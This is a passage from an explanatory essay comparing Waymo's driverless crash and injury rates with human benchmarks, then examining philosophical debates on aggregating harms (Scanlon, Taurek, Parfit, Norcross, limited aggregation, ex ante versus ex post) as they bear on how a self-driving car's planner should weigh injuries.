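| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Crashes involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |

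The cyclist figure comes from three crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate, so it is weak evidence against Waymo's own figure of 86% fewer. The overall result is much more precise, with an interval of 60% to 75% below the human rate.

Two quite different methods gave reductions in injury crashes of 81% and 82%. This agreement is reassuring, but the studies are not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the accounts of its crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read such accounts from every company. Based on the recorded points of contact, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, which Jang attributes to the way operators describe events. Human readers may do better. When Jang used the points of contact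 instead, driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes still hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them.

### San Francisco, Austin and the missing mileage

In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures differ partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes, including those that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes alone, the preprint by Teoh and colleagues gives 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of about three-quarters. Twenty of Waymo's 25 reportable crashes in the city involved no confirmed injury, and its rate of such crashes was about the same as that of human drivers.

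Most of the remaining gap comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the preprint's 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the preprint's figure to only about 1.87. Location probably explains much of the rest. The preprint's benchmark covers the whole urbanised region, including Oakland, although Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco itself. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but consider the wider region a reasonable comparison that needs fewer assumptions. The dates also differ, and Waymo has since merged its service areas around the Bay.

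Waymo's benchmark fits the question better because it estimates how people drive on the streets the taxis use, but it relies on more modelling by a company with an interest in the answer. The conclusion holds even if the two are mixed unfairly, since Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67, which includes every alleged injury, is 47% below the uncorrected regional rate of 1.27.

In Austin, the preprint found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it cautions that the sample was small, with two crashes in about 555,000 miles. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there, so its figure of 84% fewer injury crashes is more informative.

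Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can tell how often those companies' cars crash without knowing their mileage. The researchers want the government to require companies to report their monthly mileage by location, with separate totals for supervised and driverless operation. They also warn against assuming that their results will hold for other companies, or for Waymo in new places.

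### Empty taxis and average drivers

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their sample were empty, and they name this as one reason for the low injury rate. Jang, using crashes from all companies, estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that injure someone. Waymo replies that it also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. Its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so this figure suggests that the cars do avoid violent crashes.

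Empty miles also affect the choice of denominator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If the share were exactly half everywhere, Waymo would drive two miles for each passenger mile, and its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million vehicle miles would become 1.34 per million passenger miles. That is still 64% below the human rate of 3.77 per million vehicle miles. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries would also have to consider how much traffic they add.

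The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety equipment. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims conducted with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this criticism. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general, and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Newer equipment therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

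No one can calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles people drive unimpaired and with their eyes on the hazard. Waymo uses a model of such a driver to test its software in particular situations, but this doesn't provide a crash rate. The 82% is therefore a poor guide for a careful driver. It is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis, because they will replace some mixture of good and bad driving, though not necessarily an average one.

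The published rates also exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026). None of the five areas gets much snow.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious or worse" class but publishes no separate rate for them, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. If a fleet has *r* deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does better, the fleet must drive so far without a death that one no better than human drivers would manage it only 5% of the time:

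e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3.0 / r = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

This estimate comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND. Measuring the death rate takes many more miles. The relative margin of error on a count of N deaths is about 1.96/√N, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

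Waymo's cars have driven about 275 million miles and have been involved in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none in the federal reports through the end of 2024. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025, according to Tucson.com, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where an oncoming car killed the rider and drove off. Another vehicle ran into the Waymo in both crashes, but a comparison that counts crashes regardless of fault has to include them.

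The preprint is a better benchmark than the national death rate because it covers surface streets in Waymo's cities and counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Human drivers had 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six would be expected over Waymo's distance. If the two crashes above are the only ones, Waymo has had a third of the expected number, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo added some 50 million miles between its last two releases. Another release covering a similar distance with no fatal crash would bring that probability below the conventional 5% threshold, but one more fatal crash could raise it above 5% again.

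### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. She had run into the road from behind a tall SUV. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

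If the model is right, the car did well once she appeared. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. But Waymo is comparing its car with a person in the same situation, and a careful driver who noticed the double-parked vehicles, other children and crossing guard nearby might already have slowed below 17 mph. Whether a self-driving car slows early depends on how its planner weighs a small risk to an unseen child against a few seconds' delay, a tradeoff similar to the one over the cyclist's gap on the narrow road.

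NHTSA is also investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools, especially at pick-up and drop-off times, and how they respond after an impact (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation and released preliminary findings, but was still working on the case in March 2026 (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Neither agency has announced a conclusion.

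Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In one case, Land Line reports, the car stopped and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on, and the worker wrongly answered no. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said the corrected software was in place.

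### When people need not agree on harm scores

A fleet's record can sometimes settle which of two ways of driving is less harmful without any agreement about how bad each injury is. Suppose injuries fall into separate classes, such as minor, serious and fatal. Let fₖ be the fleet's rate of injuries in class *k*, bₖ the rate for human drivers and hₖ the harm score. Then

Σₖ bₖhₖ − Σₖ fₖhₖ = Σₖ (bₖ − fₖ)hₖ > 0, if fₖ < bₖ and hₖ > 0 for every k

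Every term in the sum is positive, so the fleet has the lower total whatever the scores are. Scorers 1, 2 and 3 would all prefer the fleet, as would anyone else who thinks every injury is bad to some degree.

The three scorers disagree about the blocked lane because no option causes the least harm in every class, so the choice depends on how they score each class. Braking causes an expected 0.04 deaths and no other harm. Swerving causes 0.01 deaths and 0.4 serious injuries, and moving into the bus lane causes 15 minor injuries. If the car had a fourth option that halved the passenger's risk and endangered nobody else, all three scorers would prefer it to ordinary braking.

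Waymo's figures don't quite meet the condition. Its published classes overlap, since a fatal crash also counts as a serious one and as an injury crash. This matters less than it may seem, provided that scores rise with severity. Let *m* and *s* be the scores for minor and serious injuries. If N₁ is the rate of all injury crashes, N₂ the rate of serious or fatal ones and N₃ the rate of fatal ones, the total is

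H = mN₁ + (s − m)N₂ + (1 − s)N₃

A fatal crash appears in all three terms, and its scores add up to 1, as they should. Lower rates in all three classes would therefore guarantee a lower total, even though the classes overlap. The main gap is that Waymo does not publish N₃, which has most of the weight (0.895 for Scorer 1 and 0.95 for the others).

One way around this is to assume the worst case for Waymo, in which all of its serious crashes were fatal and none of the human drivers' were. The totals below are in deaths, or their equivalent, per million miles.

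| | Waymo, if every serious crash was fatal | Human drivers, if none was |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Scorer 2 | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| Scorer 3 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

All three still prefer Waymo. This isn't proof, because under the same assumption Scorers 2 and 3 would prefer human drivers if Waymo had had six serious crashes instead of three. The calculation also treats every injury short of serious as minor, and it scores each crash only by its worst injury because the federal reports don't record how many people were hurt. But human drivers in these cities do have fatal crashes, so the true comparison is almost certainly more favourable to Waymo. The three groups disagreed about the blocked lane because they scored harms differently, but those differences give them little reason to disagree about the fleet.

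A lower crash total doesn't show who is harmed. Rear-end collisions make up about 17% of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers but 48% of its own, so a larger share of the remaining crashes injure people in the taxis and in the vehicles that run into them. Pedestrians' share falls from 9% to 4%. These shifts are easy to accept when injury crashes become less frequent for every kind of road user, as they do in Waymo's data. But crash rates don't show how the planner would choose between its passenger, two cyclists and thirty people on a bus. If such emergencies are rare enough, always sacrificing the cyclists might barely change a car's record.

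## Whether many small harms can outweigh one large harm

In the blocked lane, Scorers 1 and 2 would both rather leave the passenger with a 4% risk of death than cause fifteen expected minor injuries on the bus. Someone who accepts their scores can still hold that no number of bruises outweighs a death. Philosophers have mostly debated this using cases in which someone can help one person or many people but not both.

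The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. His injuries won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

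A utilitarian can't agree that Jones should be rescued however many people are watching. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an hour of the shocks scores 0.01, where a death scores 1, and that missing fifteen minutes of the match scores a billionth. The total harm to ten million viewers then equals the harm to Jones, and the total harm to a hundred million is ten times as great. Giving each viewer's loss a smaller score only raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh the harm to Jones.

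Scanlon explains his judgment with contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes utilitarianism as contractualism's main rival among impartial accounts of morality. For Scanlon, objections to a principle must come from individuals. Jones can object to waiting because he faces an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing part of a football match. No individual has the viewers' combined objection, so the size of the audience makes no difference.

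This makes it hard to explain why a rescuer should save two lives instead of one, since all three people have equally strong objections. Scanlon answers that the second person on the larger side breaks the tie, because she could reject any principle that let the rescuer decide exactly as if she weren't there. But this doesn't help when the harms are unequal, as when a rescuer could save either a thousand people from paralysis or one from death. In a 2002 remark quoted in Zhang's *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (2024), Scanlon called his treatment of aggregation "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory". In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he wrote that two of his contributions to this tradition, including the development of a specific theory, "may well have been mistakes". People can share his judgment about Jones without accepting the theory.

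### Taurek's coin and Parfit's reply

Taurek (1977) had taken a more extreme position in *Should the Numbers Count?*, arguing that numbers don't matter even when the harms are equal. He imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same if the drug could save fifty people instead of five.

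Taurek asks for whom five deaths are worse than one. Each of the five would lose a life, as would the one person, but nobody would lose five lives. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five rather than one, because their value to him adds up. But he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose, and no one's loss is greater because four others die too. He says the same of pain, writing that "Suffering is not additive in this way," since many people's mild headaches never add up to anyone's migraine.

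Taurek also argues that if David owned the drug, David could keep it without wronging the other five. He infers that another owner could also give it to David, unless that owner had some special obligation to the others. By the same reasoning, he would let a bystander save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. His view therefore gives no special protection to the person facing the worst harm, such as the passenger in the blocked lane.

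Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David may favour himself, but that this doesn't permit anyone else to favour him. In Parfit's view, people may refuse to give up their own arm to save a stranger's life, but a bystander with nothing to lose should save one person's life rather than another's arm. On adding harms together, he says that one person might sensibly judge that fifty minor headaches would involve more suffering than a single migraine. He thinks "more suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each, even though nobody feels the total. Parfit also thinks that saving the larger number treats people equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

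Parfit has the stronger argument here, and Taurek's view has another problem that matters for software. Suppose a rescuer can save David, or Ann, or both Ann and Bob. Taurek sees no reason to prefer David to Ann, or Ann and Bob to David. But saving Ann and Bob is surely better than saving Ann alone. No set of scores can produce this pattern, because if saving David scored the same as each of the other two options, those two would score the same as each other. A planner that rates each path with a single number therefore could not follow Taurek's view. Taurek concedes in a footnote that it isn't obvious how to extend his view to overlapping groups, and *Don’t Count on Taurek* argues that the view leads to inconsistent choices.

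Parfit's reply doesn't settle what to do about Jones, because someone can agree that numbers count when harms are equal and still want to rescue him. One explanation is that Jones would otherwise be the worst-off person, and the worst off have priority. (This principle is maximin, which some engineers have proposed as a rule for crashes.) Parfit tests it with a case in which many people spent yesterday in agony while one man had only minor pain. Today a helper can spare either the man a day of agony or each of the others a day of minor pain. Whoever isn't helped will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. The man would therefore be no worse off without help than each of the others would be, so anyone who still wants to spare him must have another reason.

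Parfit raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that the urgency of someone's claim to be helped may not match how bad the outcome would be without that help. A million minor pains could then be a worse outcome than one agony, even though a helper ought to prevent the agony. This idea later became important to people who wanted the number of people harmed to matter in some cases but not in others.

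### Norcross's chain from a death to headaches

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding up harms in all cases. He addresses consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are. Many of them hope to avoid saying that preventing enough headaches could justify a killing.

1. Some harms are worse than a mild headache but less bad than enough mild headaches. One sprained ankle, for example, is less bad than billions of headaches.
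2. The same is true at each level of severity. Enough sprained ankles are worse than a broken ankle, and so on up to some terrible mutilation, which is worse than a death if enough people suffer it.
3. "Worse than" is transitive, so if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, then X is worse than Z.
4. Some finite number of mild headaches is therefore worse than one death.
5. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative has a better outcome, it is permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent that many headaches.

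The official US injury scores contain a chain of this kind. A death scores 1, two critical injuries 1.186, five severe ones 1.330, thirteen serious ones 1.365, thirty moderate ones 1.410 and 480 minor ones 1.440. Each total is larger than the one before, so anyone who ranks outcomes by adding these scores must accept that 480 minor injuries are worse than a death.

Taurek would reject step 1, because he doesn't think a billion headaches amount to anything worse than one. Others reject the top of the chain in step 2, because they think death is worse than any number of lesser harms. Norcross replies that they would have to prefer the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe to a single death. Few people would accept that, and a break lower in the chain seems even less plausible.

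Larry Temkin, developing an example by Stuart Rachels, disputes the transitivity in step 3. He compares a series of very long lives, in which the first contains two years of excruciating torture and each later life contains slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long. Each life seems worse than the one before it, yet the last, whose worst pain is a sore hangnail, seems better than the first. Norcross doubts that anyone can judge such lives. In a series of 25, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years, and two years of torture would take up about the same share of a life that long as 2.6 minutes of an eighty-year life.

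He also describes a problem that arises if "worse than" is not transitive. The driver of a runaway trolley can press one of three buttons. The first will kill one person, the second will break a million people's legs, and the third will give ten billion people headaches. Suppose the broken legs are worse than the death, the headaches worse than the broken legs, and the death worse than the headaches. Whichever button the driver presses, another would have been better, and a car's planner in this position would likewise have no best path.

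Scanlon can accept the first four steps and reject step 5, since he doesn't think a better outcome is enough to make an act permissible. Many other critics of consequentialism would do the same. Norcross's second argument is meant to persuade them too.

### Deaths in exchange for convenience

A national speed limit of 50 mph would save many lives in the United States, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, but most people think the country has no duty to impose one. Norcross asks how they can accept these deaths for the sake of convenience but not accept a death to prevent headaches. He considers eight possible differences between the two cases and rejects them all. Anyone who replies that the limit should be 50 mph faces the same question about limits of 40 and 30 mph, and about abolishing private cars.

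Nobody can tell which people would have survived under a lower speed limit, and perhaps there is no fact about which ones would. Norcross imagines a computer that is about to spare one of two condemned prisoners, chosen by a truly random process. An official unplugs it, and both die. Nobody can name the prisoner who would have lived, but the official has done something as bad as killing one person.

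Consent might also distinguish speed limits from the headache case, since the victims of high speed limits live in a democracy, benefit from faster travel and choose to use the roads. Norcross replies that some of them are children, who can't vote, and that others never go near a car but die from air pollution caused by faster driving. The slight doubt about whether higher limits kill people doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the headache case would be just as repugnant if the victim had a tiny chance of surviving a gunshot.

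The last two are the distinctions between killing and letting die, and between intending a death and foreseeing it. Norcross says they would have to matter infinitely more than any number of deaths to be enough. He also offers a case that involves neither killing nor an intended death. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of headaches and will miss his train if he stops to save a drowning baby. Most people think he must save the baby, however many headaches result.

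This is a strong argument against anyone who claims never to trade lives for convenience. Self-driving cars constantly make these trades, for example when they pass a cyclist to save twenty seconds. But Norcross considers most of the differences separately, combining only killing with intending. Speed limits may be acceptable because several of the other differences occur together. Each person's added risk is tiny, and the people who bear it mostly share the benefit. This differs from picking someone to kill, and the difference matters for rules that carmakers set in advance.

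### Which harms count against which

Limited aggregation is meant to keep the judgment about Jones without accepting Taurek's coin flip. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Frances Kamm first outlined the position in her 2007 book *Intricate Ethics*, and Alex Voorhoeve later developed it in full. Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) starts from two common judgments. Many people would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save one person from death rather than save any number from a very minor harm.

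His principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, is meant to explain both. Everyone who stands to lose something has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would lose and the worse off they are. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The helper ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the strengths of the relevant ones and satisfies the group with the larger total. Using harm scores as a rough measure of strength, this gives

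claim *i* counts only if sᵢ ≥ t × s\*

where sᵢ is the strength of the claim, s\* is the strength of the strongest competing claim and *t* is the relevance threshold. Voorhoeve doesn't set *t* as a number. In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), he proposes counting a claim if one could sympathise with its holder's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. It is easy to sympathise with someone who would save themselves from a bedridden life rather than save a stranger from death, and hard to sympathise with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

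People disagree about which smaller harms are serious enough to count against a larger one. Taurek thinks nobody should feel bound to lose an arm to save someone else's life, and he admits that he doesn't know how to reconcile those who agree with those who don't. Limited aggregation therefore adds a disputed threshold to the disputed harm scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold *t* is one-tenth. On the official scores, a serious injury (0.105) is then just relevant to a death, so ten serious injuries outweigh a death, but a moderate injury (0.047) isn't relevant, so no number of moderate injuries does. Scorer 2, who gives a serious injury 0.05, would not let any number of serious injuries outweigh a death. If harms were simply added, using Scorer 2's score instead of the official one would only raise the number of serious injuries needed from ten to just over twenty.

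Norcross's chain also leads to a cycle. With the same threshold, five severe injuries outweigh one death, and thirty moderate injuries outweigh five severe ones. But one death outweighs thirty moderate injuries, because moderate injuries aren't relevant to a death. If a rescuer can prevent only one of these three sets of harms, another set always outweighs the one chosen, as in the trolley case. Van Gils (2019) argues that no version of the view works with more than two competing groups, and urges Scanlon's followers to give up the intuition about Jones to get a theory that works in every case. The problem is serious for a planner, which has to rank many candidate paths. An engineer could add a rule for breaking such cycles, but would need to justify it.

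### Adding people to both sides

In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) places limited aggregation between Pure Aggregation, which adds every claim, and Anti-Aggregation, which adds none. He objects that adding claims to both sides can reverse the verdict. The table shows this with official harm scores and a threshold of one-tenth.

| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group to save |
|---|---|---|---|
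| Start | 2 severe injuries: 0.532 | 20 moderate injuries: 0.940 | Group 2 |
| One person facing death joins each group | 1 death and 2 severe injuries: 1.532 | 1 death: 1.000 (moderate injuries now irrelevant) | Group 1 |
| Group 2 gains more and stronger claims than Group 1 | 1 critical and 2 severe injuries: 1.125 | 1 death: 1.000 (21 moderate injuries irrelevant) | Group 1 |

In the second row, each group gains an identical claim, which seemingly should change nothing, but the new person in Group 1 makes Group 2's moderate injuries irrelevant. The third row is stranger because Group 2 loses, even though it was ahead at the start and has since gained stronger claims than Group 1. Group 1 has gained one person facing a critical injury, while Group 2 has gained one facing death and another facing a moderate injury.

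An obvious repair is to cancel equal claims on the two sides before applying the threshold. The two deaths in the second row would then drop out, and Group 2 would win again. Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that views that avoid this kind of reversal face another when separate choices are combined. Suppose a rescuer faces these two choices.

- On Monday, she can save one person from death or thirty from moderate injuries. She prevents the death, because moderate injuries aren't relevant to it.
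- On Tuesday, she can save five people from severe injuries or one from death. She prevents the severe injuries, which total 1.330.

Now suppose she has to make both choices at once. She can save either Monday's winner and Tuesday's winners, or Monday's losers and Tuesday's loser. There is one death on each side, so the repaired rule cancels them. That leaves five severe injuries (1.330 in total) against thirty moderate ones (1.410 in total). The moderate injuries are relevant to the severe ones and add up to more harm, so she should save the two losing groups. Horton concludes that we should add harms in every case.

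Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, denies that Horton's dilemma is fatal to limited aggregation, or even a dilemma. A defender of the view can say that adding a death to both sides isn't neutral. Someone facing a moderate injury might reasonably insist on help when the people on the other side face severe injuries, but not when one of them is about to die. If a harm's relevance depends on what people could decently ask of one another, we should expect it to change when the people involved change.

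This is a reasonable answer to Tomlin's case but a less convincing one to Horton's. Combining the two choices doesn't change the people or their injuries, and engineers decide whether to combine choices when they write a planner. A company that sets one rule for two kinds of emergency might have to sacrifice people whom it would protect if it considered each kind separately. Adding up the harms avoids this problem, because a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are grouped, but it means leaving Jones where he is if the audience is large enough.

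### Judging a rule beforehand or afterwards

Jones's injury has already happened, while a carmaker chooses a driving rule before anyone is hurt. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick argues that this difference in timing matters. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, so about a thousand would die, but the rest would be fully healthy.

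If we judge *ex post*, by the outcome, each child who dies has a much stronger complaint than any child who limps. Someone who compares complaints one at a time must then choose the vaccine that saves everyone. If we judge *ex ante*, by each child's prospects, the riskier vaccine may well be better for every child, and parents would have good reason to choose it. Frick defends the *ex ante* version of contractualism, which permits the riskier vaccine even though some children will almost certainly die.

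Driving rules have the same structure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule lets self-driving cars go slightly faster in a region of 10 million people. It raises everyone's yearly risk of death by one in a million and saves everyone two hours a year. The rule causes ten extra deaths a year on average, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. If people have forty years left to live on average, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens each person's expected life by about 21 minutes.

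| How someone judges the rule | Benefit | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding everything up | 20 million hours, or about 2,280 years | 10 deaths, or about 400 years of life | Allow |
| Limited aggregation, *ex ante* | Two hours for each person | About 21 minutes of expected life for each person | Allow |
| Limited aggregation, *ex post* | Two hours for each survivor | Forty years of life for each of ten people | Forbid |

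On the *ex post* version, saving two hours isn't relevant to a death, no matter how many people save them. This version would forbid much ordinary driving. Its defenders can reply that roads also carry ambulances and get people to work, and that these benefits are large enough to count. But these benefits don't justify the last few miles per hour of speed, which bring mostly convenience.

The *ex ante* version gives a better answer to Norcross's speed-limit argument. People can accept faster traffic but refuse to kill someone to relieve headaches, because the traffic exposes each of them to only a tiny risk and also benefits them. This justification depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose the same ten deaths all occurred among 100,000 cyclists who never used the cars. Each cyclist would face an extra one-in-10,000 risk of death, which is a loss of about 35 hours of expected life, and gain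 nothing. Nobody could then justify the rule to the cyclists by saying it was good for them.

Taurek makes this point with an island threatened by a volcano. If the islanders buy a rescue ship together without knowing where they will be in an eruption, they can all agree that it should go to the larger group, since that gives everyone the best chance. He has no objection to counting numbers in this way. But if most people live in the north, the southerners know that the policy will usually favour others, and Taurek thinks they could reasonably refuse to pay an equal share. (The economist John Harsanyi used a similar idea, choosing without knowing who one will be, to defend adding in general.)

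In a later paper on risk, *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to face a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. He also argues that it is better for five million people to face that risk than for them all to have a headache for a day. If both claims are true, one death is better than five million headaches. To avoid this conclusion, each version has to reject a claim most people believe. The *ex post* version can reject the second, because that claim accepts about five deaths to prevent headaches. The *ex ante* version has to reject the first, because it treats a one-in-a-million risk as irrelevant to a certain death, so it would save one known victim and let about five unknown people die.

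Frick also argues that *ex ante* agreement is not always enough to justify a plan. A lottery to choose someone for a deadly medical experiment might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, if the experiment would save enough lives. But after the draw, nobody could justify the experiment to the person chosen. Frick therefore requires each stage of a plan to be justifiable to the people it affects at that time.

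### The passenger and the bus

This test matters in the blocked lane because the *ex ante* answer depends on when we ask. Suppose that, before the car leaves the factory, everyone is equally likely to be its passenger or any of the thirty people on the bus. On Scorers 1 and 2's numbers, each person's expected harm is then 0.040/31 if the car brakes and 0.045/31 if it enters the bus lane, so everyone should want it to brake. Scorers 1 and 2 reached the same answer by adding up the harms.

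Once the lane is blocked, braking leaves the passenger with an expected harm of 0.04, while taking the bus lane leaves each bus passenger with only 0.0015. The passenger's claim is about 27 times stronger than any bus passenger's. A limited aggregationist can ask whether someone on the bus could decently insist on avoiding a 50% chance of a bruise when this leaves a stranger with a 4% chance of dying. Most people would probably say no. If so, the bus passengers' claims are irrelevant, and the car should take the bus lane. Frick's test supports asking this question after the lane is blocked, although a manufacturer might object that there is no decision left to justify once the software is installed.

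The answer still depends on the threshold. Someone who counted claims as weak as a thirtieth of the strongest would include all thirty, get 0.045 for the bus lane against 0.040 for braking, and brake. The *ex post* version is less sensitive to the threshold. In a hundred such emergencies, braking would be expected to kill four passengers, while the bus lane would cause about 1,500 minor injuries. A death is 333 times as bad as a minor injury, so hardly anyone who believes in relevance at all would count the injuries. With a threshold of one-tenth, both versions therefore recommend the bus lane and disagree with Scorers 1 and 2.

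The *ex ante* and *ex post* versions lead to different decisions when the passenger's risk is smaller. If braking carried a 0.5% risk of death, the passenger's expected harm would be 0.005, only about three times that of each bus passenger. Judged *ex ante* during the emergency, the bus passengers' claims would count, and their total expected harm of 0.045 would easily justify braking. Judged *ex post*, a thousand such emergencies would mean a choice between about five deaths and 15,000 minor injuries, and preventing the deaths would still take priority. The *ex post* version gives the same result however small the risk becomes, if the fleet is large enough. At a risk of one in a million, the cars would injure about 15 million bus passengers for each death they prevented. This is a good reason to prefer the *ex ante* version for risks that small, but it doesn't show that adding up the bus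 passengers' harms is right when the risk is 4%.

With all three options available, limited aggregation doesn't make the scorers agree either. If harms are judged *ex ante* with a threshold of one-tenth, Scorer 1 switches from braking to the bus lane, and Scorer 3 stays with the bus lane. Scorer 2 still swerves towards the cyclists, because each bus passenger's expected harm of 0.0015 is exactly a tenth of each cyclist's 0.015, which is just enough to count. With a slightly higher threshold, Scorer 2 would choose the bus lane too.

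## Putting different people's harm scores on one scale

Suppose it is right to add up the harms to different people. Scorers 1, 2 and 3 all think so, and they still send the car three different ways. A manufacturer might try to settle this by averaging their totals, weighting each group by its share of the public. If Scorer 1's group makes up 35% of people, Scorer 2's 45% and Scorer 3's 20% (these shares are invented), the average for swerving is 0.35 × 0.052 + 0.45 × 0.030 + 0.20 × 0.030 = 0.0377. That is lower than the averages for braking (0.0400) and the bus lane (0.0390), so by this method the car should swerve.

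These averages are measured in deaths, because every scorer set a death at 1. The scorers could just as well have set a minor injury at 1 and scored everything else against it. Scorers 1 and 2 would then score a death at about 333, and Scorer 3 at 1,000. Each scorer would still choose the same manoeuvre, but the averages would change.

| | Average in deaths | Average in serious injuries | Average in minor injuries |
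|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.0400 | 0.653 | 18.67 |
| B: swerve | **0.0377** | **0.563** | 16.57 |
| C: bus lane | 0.0390 | 0.615 | **15.00** |

When minor injuries are the unit, the car moves into the bus lane, even though nobody has changed their mind. Changing the unit multiplies Scorer 3's totals by 1,000 and everyone else's by only 333, so each person in Scorer 3's group now counts as much as three people outside it.

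Scorer 3 may take bruises less seriously than the other scorers do, or may take death more seriously. Either would produce the same ratio between the two scores. Using death as the unit assumes that everyone takes death equally seriously, and using a minor injury such as a bruise assumes the same about that injury. Both choices rest on an assumption, although death looks like the neutral choice because official tables use it.

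### Personal scores and moral scores

A harm score can be personal or moral. A personal score is how bad the injury would be for the person giving the score, so a concert pianist might score a broken finger much higher than a singer would. A moral score is someone's judgment of how bad the injury is for anyone who suffers it. The pianist could accept that a car's software should count a broken finger the same no matter whose it is.

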